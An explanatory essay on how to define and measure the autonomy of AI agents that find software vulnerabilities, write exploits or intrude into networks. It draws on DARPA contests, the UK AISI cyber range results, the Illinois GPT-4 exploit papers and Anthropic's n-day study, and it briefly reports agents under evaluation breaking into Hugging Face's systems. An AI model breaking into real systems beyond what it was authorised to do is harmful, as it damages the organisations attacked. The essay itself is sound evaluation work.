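# What counts as autonomous when AI finds software vulnerabilities or breaks into systems

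## What a claim of autonomy has to specify

Human specialists have long used automated tools to find flaws in software and to break into computers through those flaws. Since 2024, AI companies, security firms and university groups have announced AI systems that do some or all of this work "autonomously". Most of these systems are agents, in which a large language model repeatedly issues commands to a computer, reads the output and picks the next step. Many of the announcements have met objections, often from people who accept the facts and dispute only whether the system should be called autonomous.

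The meaning of "autonomous" matters because people act on the word. AI companies have set thresholds of cyber capability that determine which safeguards a model needs before release. Forecasters assign probabilities to when the first "autonomous" attack will happen. And a company that buys an "autonomous" security tool may stop watching it closely when it still needs supervision. Mayoral-Vilches (2025) makes this danger central to his case for stricter terms in *Cybersecurity AI*.

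### From a flaw to a break-in

Quillprint, an invented program, prints address labels in warehouses. It receives each label over the network as a small file containing a number that gives the length of the address, followed by the address itself. Quillprint sets aside 64 bytes of memory and copies in as many bytes as the number specifies, without checking that they fit. A 400-byte address therefore overwrites whatever lies next to those 64 bytes. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something its owner forbids.

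A researcher might find the flaw by reading the source code or by running a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. At first the result is only a candidate, because another part of the server might reject long labels before they reach the faulty line. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real, in this case a 400-byte label that crashes Quillprint. An exploit is a working input or program that lets an attacker gain something from the flaw, such as a label whose surplus bytes carry the attacker's own instructions and get the server to run them. Turning a crash into an exploit of that kind can be difficult, because modern operating systems have defences against this sort of overwriting.

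The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers do not know of it. (Some papers use "zero-day" for a flaw that is unknown only to the model under test, which is a much weaker condition.) Once the finder reports it, the maintainers triage the report, sorting real bugs from false ones and serious from minor, and then write, test and release a patch. Meanwhile, the finder usually keeps the details private for a fixed period. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) gives the common period as 90 days and points out that the practice assumes discovery is scarce. The paper cites one estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. After disclosure or a patch, the flaw becomes an n-day (some papers write "one-day"), which attackers can still use against every warehouse that has not updated.

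Ko (2020), in *Cyber Autonomy*, compares how long defenders and attackers take. Defenders need X + Y + Z, where X is the time from discovery of a vulnerability to its announcement, Y the time to develop a patch and Z the time to install it. Attackers need a time A to build an exploit from a public announcement, or B to build one from a zero-day of their own. Defenders lose when A or B is shorter than X + Y + Z. (For A, the comparison slightly overstates the attackers' advantage, because A is counted from the announcement, after X has ended.) Installation alone can take a long time. Ko cites an average of 39 days in 2018, and Lbath and colleagues cite a study of enterprises in which a patch could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

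The Quillprint flaw will probably get a number in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Authorised organisations assign the numbers. They include software makers, open-source projects, researchers and companies that run bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws). The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A crash alone can meet that test, because it makes the printer unavailable. If the maker of a product decides that a vulnerability exists, other organisations in the program should agree.

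The definition of a vulnerability leaves some room for interpretation. The *Vulnerabilities* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses an older wording about weaknesses in "computational logic", which fits a missing length check better than a dangerous default setting. Under the current rules, insecure default settings should normally count. Two conditions that cause harm only in combination count as one vulnerability, and whether a maintainer could fix two problems independently helps determine if they are separate. So when a company announces how many vulnerabilities its AI found, the total depends partly on how somebody grouped them.

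An intrusion involves more than exploiting a vulnerability. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) divides it into three stages: work before exploitation, initial access and execution, and work after exploitation. It draws on two standard models of attacks, the Cyber Kill Chain and MITRE ATT&CK. In the warehouse, an attacker might scan the company's network, find the print server and work out which version of Quillprint it runs. A malicious label would then give the attacker control of the print service. From there, the attacker would gain administrator rights, move to other machines, keep a hidden channel open for commands, and copy out the customer database, which was the goal.

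An intrusion doesn't require a zero-day, since an n-day or a stolen password can be enough. A researcher can also find and prove a zero-day on a laptop without touching anyone else's system. The claims that an AI found an unknown vulnerability and that it carried out an intrusion therefore need separate evidence.

### What a forecast question needs

A forecast question asks for the probability of a future event, for instance "Will an AI autonomously find a zero-day in widely used software before 2028?" Its resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, tell question writers to define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, name authoritative sources and think through edge cases. They also recommend forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's test of whether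 a genuine clairvoyant could answer the question definitively. One example they give of a question that does poorly on this test is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply.

"Autonomously find a zero-day" has the same problem. A clairvoyant could watch every keystroke of the hunt for the Quillprint bug and still not know whether it was found autonomously, because the phrase doesn't specify which human keystrokes would disqualify the claim.

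Question writers therefore use a proxy that somebody can look up. Metaculus encourages this by rejecting most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Proxies can also fail, and the forum post *types of specification problems in forecasting* gives an example, a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the question resolved No because the criteria required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. A question about AI hacking that requires, say, a CVE record that credits an AI system could go wrong in the same way.

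### Five choices in every claim

A claim of autonomy has to specify which parts of the work people did. Somebody chose Quillprint as the target, got it running on a test machine, wrote the instructions, perhaps helped the agent when it got stuck, threw out the false reports and wrote to the maintainers. A high test score does not show which of these jobs a person did. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and metrics, separates autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without user involvement, from capability, how well it performs on benchmarks. It finds that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

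Specialists use the word "autonomy" in incompatible ways. Ko means something closer to a partnership, in which a user without technical training sets the strategy and software carries it out, and he says explicitly that this is "not full automation". In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that existing approaches still depend on human intervention throughout the search for vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues, however, date the first discovery without human intervention to mid-2025. Both are probably right, because Lbath and colleagues record the best result anyone has shown, while Bajaj and colleagues describe common practice.

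A claim of autonomy has to specify what kind of system did the work. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, gives it tools, splits up the work, repeats runs and filters the results. If a general model finds the Quillprint bug after a bare instruction, the credit goes to the model, but if it does so inside a harness that a team spent a year tuning for this sort of flaw, it's fair to ask what the model contributed. Lbath and colleagues rate the model and harness together, so they don't have to split the credit. They also record who could use the combination: only the organisation that built it, selected partners and customers, anyone who signs up, or anyone, because the model's weights are open to download. They count a public model in a private harness as private.

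A claim of autonomy has to specify whether the target was real. Testers often use seeded bugs, which are vulnerabilities the organisers put into the software on purpose, or a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. These have an answer key, which makes scoring easier, but they also guarantee that there is something to find, which real software does not. Lbath and colleagues treat a seeded bug as benchmark evidence even when the program around it is real. The distinction affects how to read totals like the one in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which put 39 of 47 offensive systems at Level 3 of its own autonomy scale but noted that such agents often work inside sandboxes, closed environments where they can do no outside harm.

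A claim of autonomy has to specify how severe and exploitable the bug was. The standard measure of severity is the CVSS score, which runs from 0 to 10, with 7 or more counting as High or Critical. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses a different cut-off. It calls a vulnerability high-impact when the part of the score that rates damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is above the median for all CVEs published since January 2024. That cut-off is relative, so it would rise if enough worse bugs were published. Exploitability is a separate matter. A label that runs the attacker's code on Quillprint's machine is much more dangerous than one that only crashes Quillprint, but if Quillprint accepts labels only from the machine it runs on, an attacker elsewhere has to get onto that machine first.

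A claim of autonomy has to specify the evidence for it, which Lbath and colleagues sort into three grades. E1 is a result that only the system's builder reports. E2 adds details that others can check, such as named targets, advisories or logs. E3 is a result that an independent party has confirmed. But confirming a bug is much easier than confirming how it was found. Quillprint's maintainers can run the 400-byte label and watch their program crash, but they can't tell from the crash whether a person steered the agent towards the faulty line.

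CVE records do not fill this gap. Lbath and colleagues report that only 43% of those from the first ten months of 2026 name any finder, and that between 2.4% and 2.8% in each quarter name an AI system. They treat the AI figure as a lower bound because most records name no tool. Mayoral-Vilches complains that public accounts tend to be redacted walkthroughs, and would like builders to publish complete logs, including the agent's reasoning and the raw attack inputs. That seems the right thing to ask for, although complete logs could expose bugs that have not been patched.

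### Two scales borrowed from cars

The best-known scale for grading autonomy is the Society of Automotive Engineers' (SAE) levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5 according to how much of the driving is left to the human. At Level 2, the car steers and accelerates while the driver monitors it constantly. At Level 3, the driver may relax but must be ready to take over. A Level 5 car needs no steering wheel. Several authors have adapted the idea to hacking, using similar level numbers but defining them differently.

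| Level | Mayoral-Vilches (Levels 0–5) | Lbath and colleagues (A0–A5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The professional uses no tools at all | The system contributes nothing to the task |
| 1 | Ordinary tools help; people make every decision | The system advises; a person performs every action |
| 2 | A language model suggests plans; people carry them out | The system performs specific steps that a person sets |
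| 3 | The system runs complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios; people handle edge cases, validation and mitigation | The system plans and runs the whole task; a person prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck |
| 4 | The system covers the whole assessment, suggested countermeasures included, with minimal intervention but under human oversight | The system completes the task on a given target without any human intervention |
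| 5 | The system handles all tasks in all conditions without people | The system also chooses its own targets and works across many of them over long periods |

Mayoral-Vilches, a roboticist, starts from the premise that automation and autonomy differ in kind. Automation executes predefined tasks without human intervention, like a factory robot that makes the same weld thousands of times, while autonomy requires adapting to situations that the designers never programmed. A fuzzer that runs unattended against Quillprint for a month is therefore fully automated but not autonomous. An agent that reads the code, forms a guess about the length field and writes a label to test it has at least some autonomy, even if a person is watching it work.

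His levels depend on which of four activities a system performs: planning, scanning (detecting vulnerabilities), exploiting and mitigating (applying countermeasures). Level 2 covers planning only, Level 3 adds scanning and exploiting, and Level 4 adds mitigating. Level 5 covers the same activities as Level 4 and differs only in human oversight. A system is at Level 3 at most if people have to click to approve steps, and it cannot be at Level 5 if they hold a veto anywhere, even in a review after the fact. By this standard no Level 5 system existed in June 2025. He wrote that the level might remain theoretical, though he also thought full autonomy might well be attainable in the coming years. His example for Level 4, the highest level that any system occupies, is CAI, an open-source hacking framework developed by Alias Robotics, where he works. He has an obvious interest in that placement,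 though he hedges it by calling CAI work "towards this level".

The scale is not very stable either. The original defined Level 0 as work without tools of any kind and Level 1 as work with ordinary tools. Four months later, *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the same framework, described Level 0 as work without AI assistance and Level 1 as basic help from AI. It also allowed the AI to perform tasks such as scanning under supervision at Level 2, but its table kept the old categories. Anyone who cites "Level 2" therefore has to say which version they mean.

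In a November 2026 preprint, Lbath and colleagues, several of them at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, rate four tasks separately instead of giving each system a single level. The tasks are discovering a vulnerability, validating it (confirming or rejecting a candidate and, if it is real, proving it), patching it, and validating the patch. A working exploit counts as proof that a vulnerability is real, but the assessment doesn't cover anything an attacker does with the exploit afterwards, so the scale has no level for an intrusion itself.

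The boundaries that matter for present-day agents lie between A3, A4 and A5. From A3 upward, the system plans and runs the task itself. At A3, a person still sets up each target or gets the system moving again when it is stuck. At A4, a person names the target and nobody intervenes afterwards. At A5, the system picks its own targets, works through many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures. Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level, on the grounds that this check is how anyone measures whether they are correct. Mayoral-Vilches counts the same check as human involvement, and this disagreement is central to the argument over XBOW, an AI system that topped a bug-hunting leaderboard in 2025.

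Correctness gets its own scale. It measures precision, the number of delivered results that hold up divided by the number delivered:

- C0, below the bar: most results do not hold up.
- C1, capable: most hold up, but each is still worth checking.
- C2, expert: results hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published an expert rate.
- C3, expert in audited code: C2 precision on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years, with evidence of grade E2 or E3.

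A system gets an autonomy level only if it scores C1 or higher. Without this rule, an agent that ran unattended and sent maintainers a thousand invented bugs would be rated A4. The chosen measure, precision, leaves out the vulnerabilities that a system misses, which nobody can count in real software, so an agent that reports very little can score very well. Lbath and colleagues partly guard against this by requiring further support before a small sample can set a level.

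Applying the scale still takes judgement. AI agents did the first round of scoring, sorting the evidence into 16 combinations of task and access. When two of the authors scored the same 16, they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level in only 10. The two authors then wrote down their scoring preferences, the agents scored everything again, and agreement on the highest level rose to 15 of 16. The two authors, who had both helped to design the scale, agreed with each other on 88% of the individual results that both had rated.

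### One night's work on both scales

Suppose an engineer at a security firm gives an agent the address of Quillprint's source code, tells it to find and prove vulnerabilities, and goes home. Overnight the agent compiles the program, picks the parts worth examining and writes test labels. By morning it has produced 20 reports, each with a label that supposedly crashes Quillprint. The firm requires the engineer's approval before any report is sent. She rejects five that turn out to be false and approves the other 15, and Quillprint's maintainers confirm 14.

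By Lbath and colleagues' definitions, this is A4 in both discovery and validation, because nobody intervened between the instruction and the reports. Of the agent's 20 reports, 14 were correct, a precision of 70%, which gives C1. The maintainers saw only 15 reports, so they would calculate 93% and might well call the agent an expert. The definition implies counting all 20, since the agent delivered them, but outsiders seldom learn that number. The agent neither wrote nor checked patches, so both tasks stay at A0.

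On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, the same night's work is Level 3, "semi-automated", because the agent offered no countermeasures and a person had to approve the reports. Either reason would be enough on its own. A forecast question asking whether an AI had reached "Level 4 autonomy" in finding vulnerabilities would resolve Yes on one scale and No on the other.

A small change to the story can change one rating and not the other. If the engineer had compiled Quillprint and set up the test machine herself, Lbath and colleagues would have grounds to rate the agent A3, but Mayoral-Vilches would still rate it Level 3. If the agent had also proposed countermeasures and the firm had dropped the approval step, he could move it to Level 4, while its rating for discovery would stay at A4. If only four of the 20 reports had been real, the night would not count as A4, because most of the results failed.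 The agent would still be at Level 3, because Mayoral-Vilches's table has no column for correctness.

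## DARPA's contests and the UK's simulated network: success on targets built for a test

The engineer in the Quillprint example left her agent alone overnight, then threw out its false reports. In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest that allowed no human help during play. Seven computer systems, none of which used a large language model, competed in Las Vegas on 4 August. For more than eight hours, they found flaws in unfamiliar programs, patched their own copies and attacked one another.

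### The all-machine contest of 2016

More than 100 teams entered the contest, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page. Their entries were "cyber reasoning systems", a term specialists still use for software that finds and repairs vulnerabilities by itself. The final was a game of capture the flag, a common kind of hacking competition. Each system had to discover vulnerabilities, prove them by attacking its opponents, and patch its own software before the opponents attacked it. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

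Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, name fuzzing and symbolic execution as the techniques demonstrated. Symbolic execution treats a program's input as an unknown, as in algebra, and works out which values send the program down a given path. A fuzzer might find Quillprint's missing length check by chance after trying many random labels, whereas symbolic execution could derive from the code that any length above 64 writes past the reserved memory.

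DARPA made the targets for the contest. Communications of the ACM reported that the programs ran on DECREE, a Linux-based operating system that DARPA supplied. The network had no connection to the outside world. DARPA (2016) described the programs as custom software that had never been analysed before and contained an array of hidden bugs. Nine years later, Kim and colleagues called the whole setting "contrived".

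In 2016 these machines found and proved vulnerabilities that nobody had told them about, without human help, and they also wrote exploits and patches. That counts as autonomous discovery unless the vulnerabilities must also have been unknown to everyone else. The organisers had planted the bugs, so they were zero-days only in the weak sense of being unknown to the contestants. Anyone who dates the first autonomous discovery to the 2020s is therefore assuming that the software has to be real, or that a language model has to do the work, and should say which.

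Mayoral-Vilches's distinction between automation and autonomy is another possible reason to discount the result. But it is hard to see how the distinction could exclude Mayhem without also casting doubt on the autonomy of a language model that runs the same loop of commands on every target. A symbolic execution engine applies the same procedure to every program, which looks more like automation. Yet the programs were new to the machines, and the machines deployed patches in response to attacks so fast that Mike Walker, who managed the contest for DARPA, said he was amazed.

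The 2016 contest also shows that a system can be fully autonomous and still far less skilled than people. Mayhem was then the best fully autonomous hacking system in the world. The organisers of capture the flag at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, invited it to play against human experts for about 48 hours. Walker warned that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking".

### The AI Cyber Challenge

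DARPA returned to the problem in 2023 with the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which it ran with the US government's health research agency, ARPA-H. This time the targets were real open-source programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and entrants could use commercial language models. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 to seven. The scored final round opened on 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results that August.

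The rules kept people out while the systems were running. Trail of Bits, the security firm that later finished second, explained in an early summary, *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), that a system could get no human help while it found and patched vulnerabilities. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. DARPA promised in its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) that nobody would learn the targets before the round began, and it could disqualify a team for "phoning home". Kim and colleagues add that the systems could use the internet only to reach approved language models and to get whatever they needed to build themselves.

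People did a great deal beforehand, however. The teams had two years to design their systems, and three unscored practice rounds between April and June 2025 let them find and fix problems. The organisers prepared every scored target, supplying tools to compile it and at least one entry point, a small program that passes test data to part of the software. (The rules call these entry points harnesses, which are unrelated to the harness around a language model.) For Quillprint, an entry point would be a short program that passes the tester's label straight to the label-reading code, so that nobody has to set up a print server.

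For the 2025 contest, DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that lets an input crash the software through one of these entry points. The finalists therefore did not have to take control of anything. In this respect the contest was less demanding than the 2016 one, in which the machines had to attack each other.

Tasks were either full scans or delta scans. In a full scan, the flaw could be anywhere in the program. In a delta scan, the system received a recent change to the code and had to find the flaw that change introduced. Delta scans made up 32 of the 48 scored tasks. The changes with seeded bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, far less code to search than Wireshark's 4.9 million lines. Eight delta scans had no seeded bug and were included only so that systems could look for real ones.

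These details come from *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), for which Zhang, Park and colleagues studied the code of all seven finalists and the contest's own database. Some of them built the winning system or organised the contest, and Team Atlanta, the winner, helped to fund the work, but they are frank about the weaknesses of the system and the contest.

Each of the seven teams built a larger system that used language models, rather than giving a general model a bare instruction. Team Atlanta's Atlantis combined several independent bug-finding modules with eight different patching agents. Shellphish built a system with 53 components. Trail of Bits divided the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where older tools fell short, while 42-b3yond-6ug restricted language models to supporting jobs, such as writing starting inputs for a fuzzer. Theori gave its models the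 most freedom. Anyone forecasting what "an AI" can do would have to decide whether all of these systems count, since some were largely conventional software with a language model attached.

### What the systems found

The final lasted about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models, and no team used up either budget. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven systems together found 54 of 63 seeded bugs, or 86%, and patched 43. At the semifinal, DARPA (2024) had counted 22 found and 15 patched, which it later expressed as 37% and 25%. (DARPA's announcement describes the final's patching rate of 68% as a share of the bugs identified. In fact 43 is 68% of all 63 seeded bugs, and 80% of the 54 that the systems found.)

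The 86% is a combined score for seven systems. Kim and colleagues report that their own entry, Atlantis, found 43 vulnerabilities, or 61% of the 70 that the organisers then believed they had planted. DARPA later corrected the total to 63.

The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA compared this with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a bounty pays for a confirmed bug, while the $152 paid for an attempt. The figure also leaves out development and covers only the cost of running a finished system. Each team received $100,000 in computing and $150,000 in model credits to build its system. Spread over the final's 53 projects (five of which were unscored), those credits would come to about $4,700 per project, before salaries.

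The organisers knew where the seeded bugs were, so Zhang and colleagues could test how much the language models contributed. They ran ordinary fuzzers, with no language model, on the entry points that led to those bugs, in three separate runs of up to six hours each. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 bugs: 30 of the 40 in C programs and 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs tend to need more structure. The finalists found 22 bugs that the fuzzers had missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mostly to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, in which the system already had a good idea of where to look.

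The comparison slightly favors the fuzzers, since they were run only on entry points known to lead to a bug. Even so, it suggests that older tools could have achieved about 32 of the 54 successes. The other 22 are better evidence of progress since 2016. Several required an input that passed through a text encoding or compression step before reaching the faulty code, and random changes to data seldom produce such an input.

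The ban on human help affected reliability most. Compiling Wireshark's 47 entry points took about a terabyte of disk space, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this crippled the systems of Trail of Bits and Theori, whose scores stopped rising about halfway through. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission software lost that team most of its points for patches. Normally, an engineer would have restarted the machine or cleared the disk within minutes. Atlantis scored 392.8 points against 219.4 for the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps in the final scores to stability. The final was therefore a fair test of unattended operation but a poor guide to which team had the best method for finding bugs.

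Experts had to read the patches by hand afterwards, because a patch can stop the crash and pass every automatic test while leaving the fault in place or breaking something else. Zhang and colleagues tried two general-purpose patching agents on the same bugs. Of the patches that passed all automatic checks, 38% from one agent and 46% from the other were wrong. For the more accurate finalists, the share was 16% to 21%.

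The systems also found real bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, 12 in Java programs and six in C, with patches for 11, and every team found at least one. The maintainers had discovered and fixed one of the 18 in parallel. Zhang and colleagues count 25 real vulnerabilities in 10 projects, 12 of them patched, and do not explain the difference. An earlier version of Atlantis had already found a flaw in the SQLite database engine during the semifinal. By either count, the systems found zero-days in the strict sense in widely used software, and no person could intervene while they ran. This contest had most of what the 2016 contest lacked, but the systems still only had to cause a crash through an entry point that somebody had supplied, which is weak evidence of how dangerous the bugs were.

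### Why a seeded bug counts for less

Lbath and colleagues nevertheless treat the 54 seeded bugs only as supporting evidence. They want to know what a system has achieved on real software and how much of the work a person still did, and they think scores on prepared targets don't establish either.

The AIxCC organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand, modelled them on past vulnerabilities, and decided how hard each would be. In Wireshark, systemd and the proxy program shadowsocks, they mainly wanted to test patching and the sorting of duplicates, so they deliberately planted some easy bugs that fuzzers could find. A few bugs were backdoors with a tell-tale label, and the fix was to delete them. A score of 86% on this collection doesn't give the probability of finding the next bug in curl, because the bugs still in curl are those that years of fuzzing and review have missed.

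The organisers supplied the build tools and entry points, so a strict reader could put the AIxCC finalists at A3 on Lbath and colleagues' scale, where a person still sets up each target, instead of A4. Five projects in the final came without entry points, and DARPA left them out of the scoring. Zhang and colleagues call the finalists "fully autonomous" throughout their paper, but they also list "full autonomy" as an idea for future contests, meaning systems that write their own entry points and cope with any build process.

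The totals also don't fully separate seeded vulnerabilities from real ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 63 "synthetic" vulnerabilities include a few real zero-days that the organisers came across while preparing the challenges. Excluding benchmark results matters less than it once did, because by late 2026 there was enough evidence from real software to do without them. Lbath and colleagues redrew their map of AI capability under stricter and looser standards of evidence, and their main conclusions about finding and validating bugs did not depend on benchmark results.

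### An intrusion on a simulated network

AIxCC tested only the crash and the patch. Lbath and colleagues leave intrusion out of their scale because they know of no comparable way to check whether an intrusion is correct. A cyber range provides such a check because its designers define each step and the end point in advance.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours, by the Institute's estimate. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a later saved version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

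Finishing a 32-step attack even occasionally requires high reliability at each step. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, a system would need to succeed at about 96% of them to finish 3 times in 10, and at about 98% to finish 6 times in 10. Real steps are not equally hard, so the failures probably cluster at a few difficult points. Still, the calculation shows why a small increase in the average success rate per step can move a system quite suddenly from partial progress to full completion on a long range.

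Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The results are good evidence that the model can complete the range, since a single success shows that, but weak evidence that its success rate doubled in a month.

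The Institute said that its range lacked some features of real networks, including active defenders, people who watch for intruders and respond to them. Their absence could matter a great deal in a long attack. If each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance of alerting someone who then threw the attacker out, an attacker who made no technical mistakes would still finish only about 19% of the time. The 5% figure is an assumption, and many companies would take days to notice an intruder. But a system that has only attacked an undefended network has not needed to avoid detection, so its score doesn't show whether it could.

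### What each kind of target can prove

Targets built for a test offer advantages that real ones can't. Seven AIxCC teams faced the same bugs under the same budgets, and Zhang and colleagues could later run a plain fuzzer on those bugs to learn how many had required a better tool. Organisers can also plant false reports. AIxCC sent out 13 reports of flaws, five of them false, and the best system judged 10 of the 13 correctly. A simulated network can be reset after every attempt, whereas a real company would change its passwords after a break-in, and few companies would agree to ten break-ins.

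A model may have read about a famous vulnerability during training, and if so, finding it again shows only recall. The AIxCC organisers wrote new bugs mainly for this reason. New artificial bugs test discovery better than old real ones, though new real bugs are better than either.

Success on built targets may not carry over to real software, and Bajaj and colleagues had mixed results with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Using fuzzers partly directed by a language model, they found about 200 distinct crashes, more than 20 of which now have CVE numbers. One was a timing error in the kernel's networking code that could free the same piece of memory twice. It had survived more than four years of continuous fuzzing and repeated code review. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the cause from a crash report and wrote a proof of vulnerability in several hours, without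 manual effort. Up to this stage, the skills that AIxCC tested had carried over to one of the most thoroughly examined programs in the world.

The agent needed human help to turn the crash into an exploit. The kernel detects the double release and kills the program responsible before an attacker can take advantage of it. The agent spent two days trying to get around this defence and failed. A human expert then saw that an unrelated networking component could delay the second release, leaving a gap long enough to exploit. The expert also had to steer the agent towards a suitable way of reclaiming the freed memory. The agent then finished the exploit, which won a $10,000 bounty from Google. Stronger models have appeared since, so the same bug might need less help today. But test designers can easily leave out defences of this kind, and under the AIxCC rules the agent would have scored full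 marks for discovery before encountering this one.

A real intrusion can show that AI agents are able to succeed outside a simulation, but unlike a test, it doesn't provide a success rate. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To estimate how often such agents succeed, we would need to know how many other real networks they had tried, how well those networks were defended, and how often the agents gave up or got caught.

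## The first "zero-day" claims of 2024: the Illinois experiments and Google's Big Sleep

Before the AI Cyber Challenge chose its finalists in August 2024, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published two papers on hacking agents that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. In April the group reported that an agent could autonomously exploit published vulnerabilities, and in June that teams of agents could exploit zero-days. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the wording of the claims still matters because at least one later survey repeats the zero-day claim in a stronger form than the experiment supports.

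### GPT-4 and 15 published flaws

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software that they could reproduce on their own machines. Most were in websites and website plugins, and a few in Python packages and a tool for running containers. Fourteen had CVE numbers, and eight were high or critical severity.

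The agent was only 91 lines of code. It gave GPT-4 a web browser, a terminal, a code interpreter, a file editor, web search and a prompt that encouraged it to be creative and not give up. GPT-4 could read the CVE description, issue a command, look at the result and choose the next command. The researchers then checked by hand whether the exploit had worked.

Given each flaw's description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, which is the 87% in the paper's abstract. A single attempt worked only 40% of the time. The higher figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying, but on a real website four failed attempts might alert the owner. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none of the flaws.

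Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws, or 7%. It tended to settle on one type of attack, such as slipping database commands into a form, and didn't try another. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it.

Their own results cast some doubt on this conclusion. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct vulnerability in five cases but exploited only one of them. The description must therefore have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them, either by containing useful details or by letting the agent look up the rest. If it had only told the agent where to look, the agent should have exploited most of the flaws it found by itself.

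Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, thought the agent had probably looked up the rest. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long, through links in the flaws' National Vulnerability Database entries. An agent with web search could have found them just as easily. He also gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits include. In his view, the Illinois paper showed that GPT-4 was good at joining existing pieces together, which is useful automation, but not that it could write an exploit itself.

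Outsiders could not settle the matter. Fang and colleagues had withheld their prompt at OpenAI's request, offering it only to people who asked, and Rohlf complained that they had released neither the agent's code nor its output. The drop from 87% to 7% doesn't settle it either, because an agent that doesn't know which flaw it is looking for can't search for the matching exploit. But web search can't be the whole explanation, because the other nine models ran in the same framework and exploited nothing.

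Rohlf denies in his title that the agents acted autonomously, but most of his argument is about their capability. An agent that looks up a public exploit, adapts it to the target and runs it without help is acting autonomously, and criminals use public exploits too. Rohlf's evidence does weaken Fang and colleagues' suggestion that their result might reflect an "emergent capability" in GPT-4. To show that, they would have needed to switch off the web search.

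### Exploiting patched flaws in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, in which Xiao, Abbott and colleagues tested several Claude models without internet access. They gave the models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. For each patch, a model received the changed lines of code, the name of the component, a severity rating and two working copies of the engine, one from before the fix and one from after. It didn't receive the public advisory or the bug reporter's test case.

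Claude Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched engine, but not the patched one, in 14 of the 18 cases. It then produced eight working exploits. To count, an exploit had to read a random secret from a file that the engine's restrictions made inaccessible, and it had to fail against the patched version. The first took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a public model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, produced two.

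Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. The models had to work from compiled programs, a rough reconstruction of the code and Microsoft's short advisories. Xiao and colleagues used 21 Windows kernel flaws, all dating from after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview crashed the system in 18 cases, and in eight of those it also gave an ordinary user account full control. No other model achieved that. The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each.

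Anthropic was testing its own models, and its staff still did some of the work. They selected the patches, prepared the files and divided the Firefox task into two stages, so that each exploit attempt began from a crash that a model had already produced. They also ran the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, so an attacker would probably have had to get past further defences. Still, this is much better evidence than the Illinois group had in 2024, because the models can't have copied these exploits from the web and the checks did not depend on a researcher's interpretation of a log.

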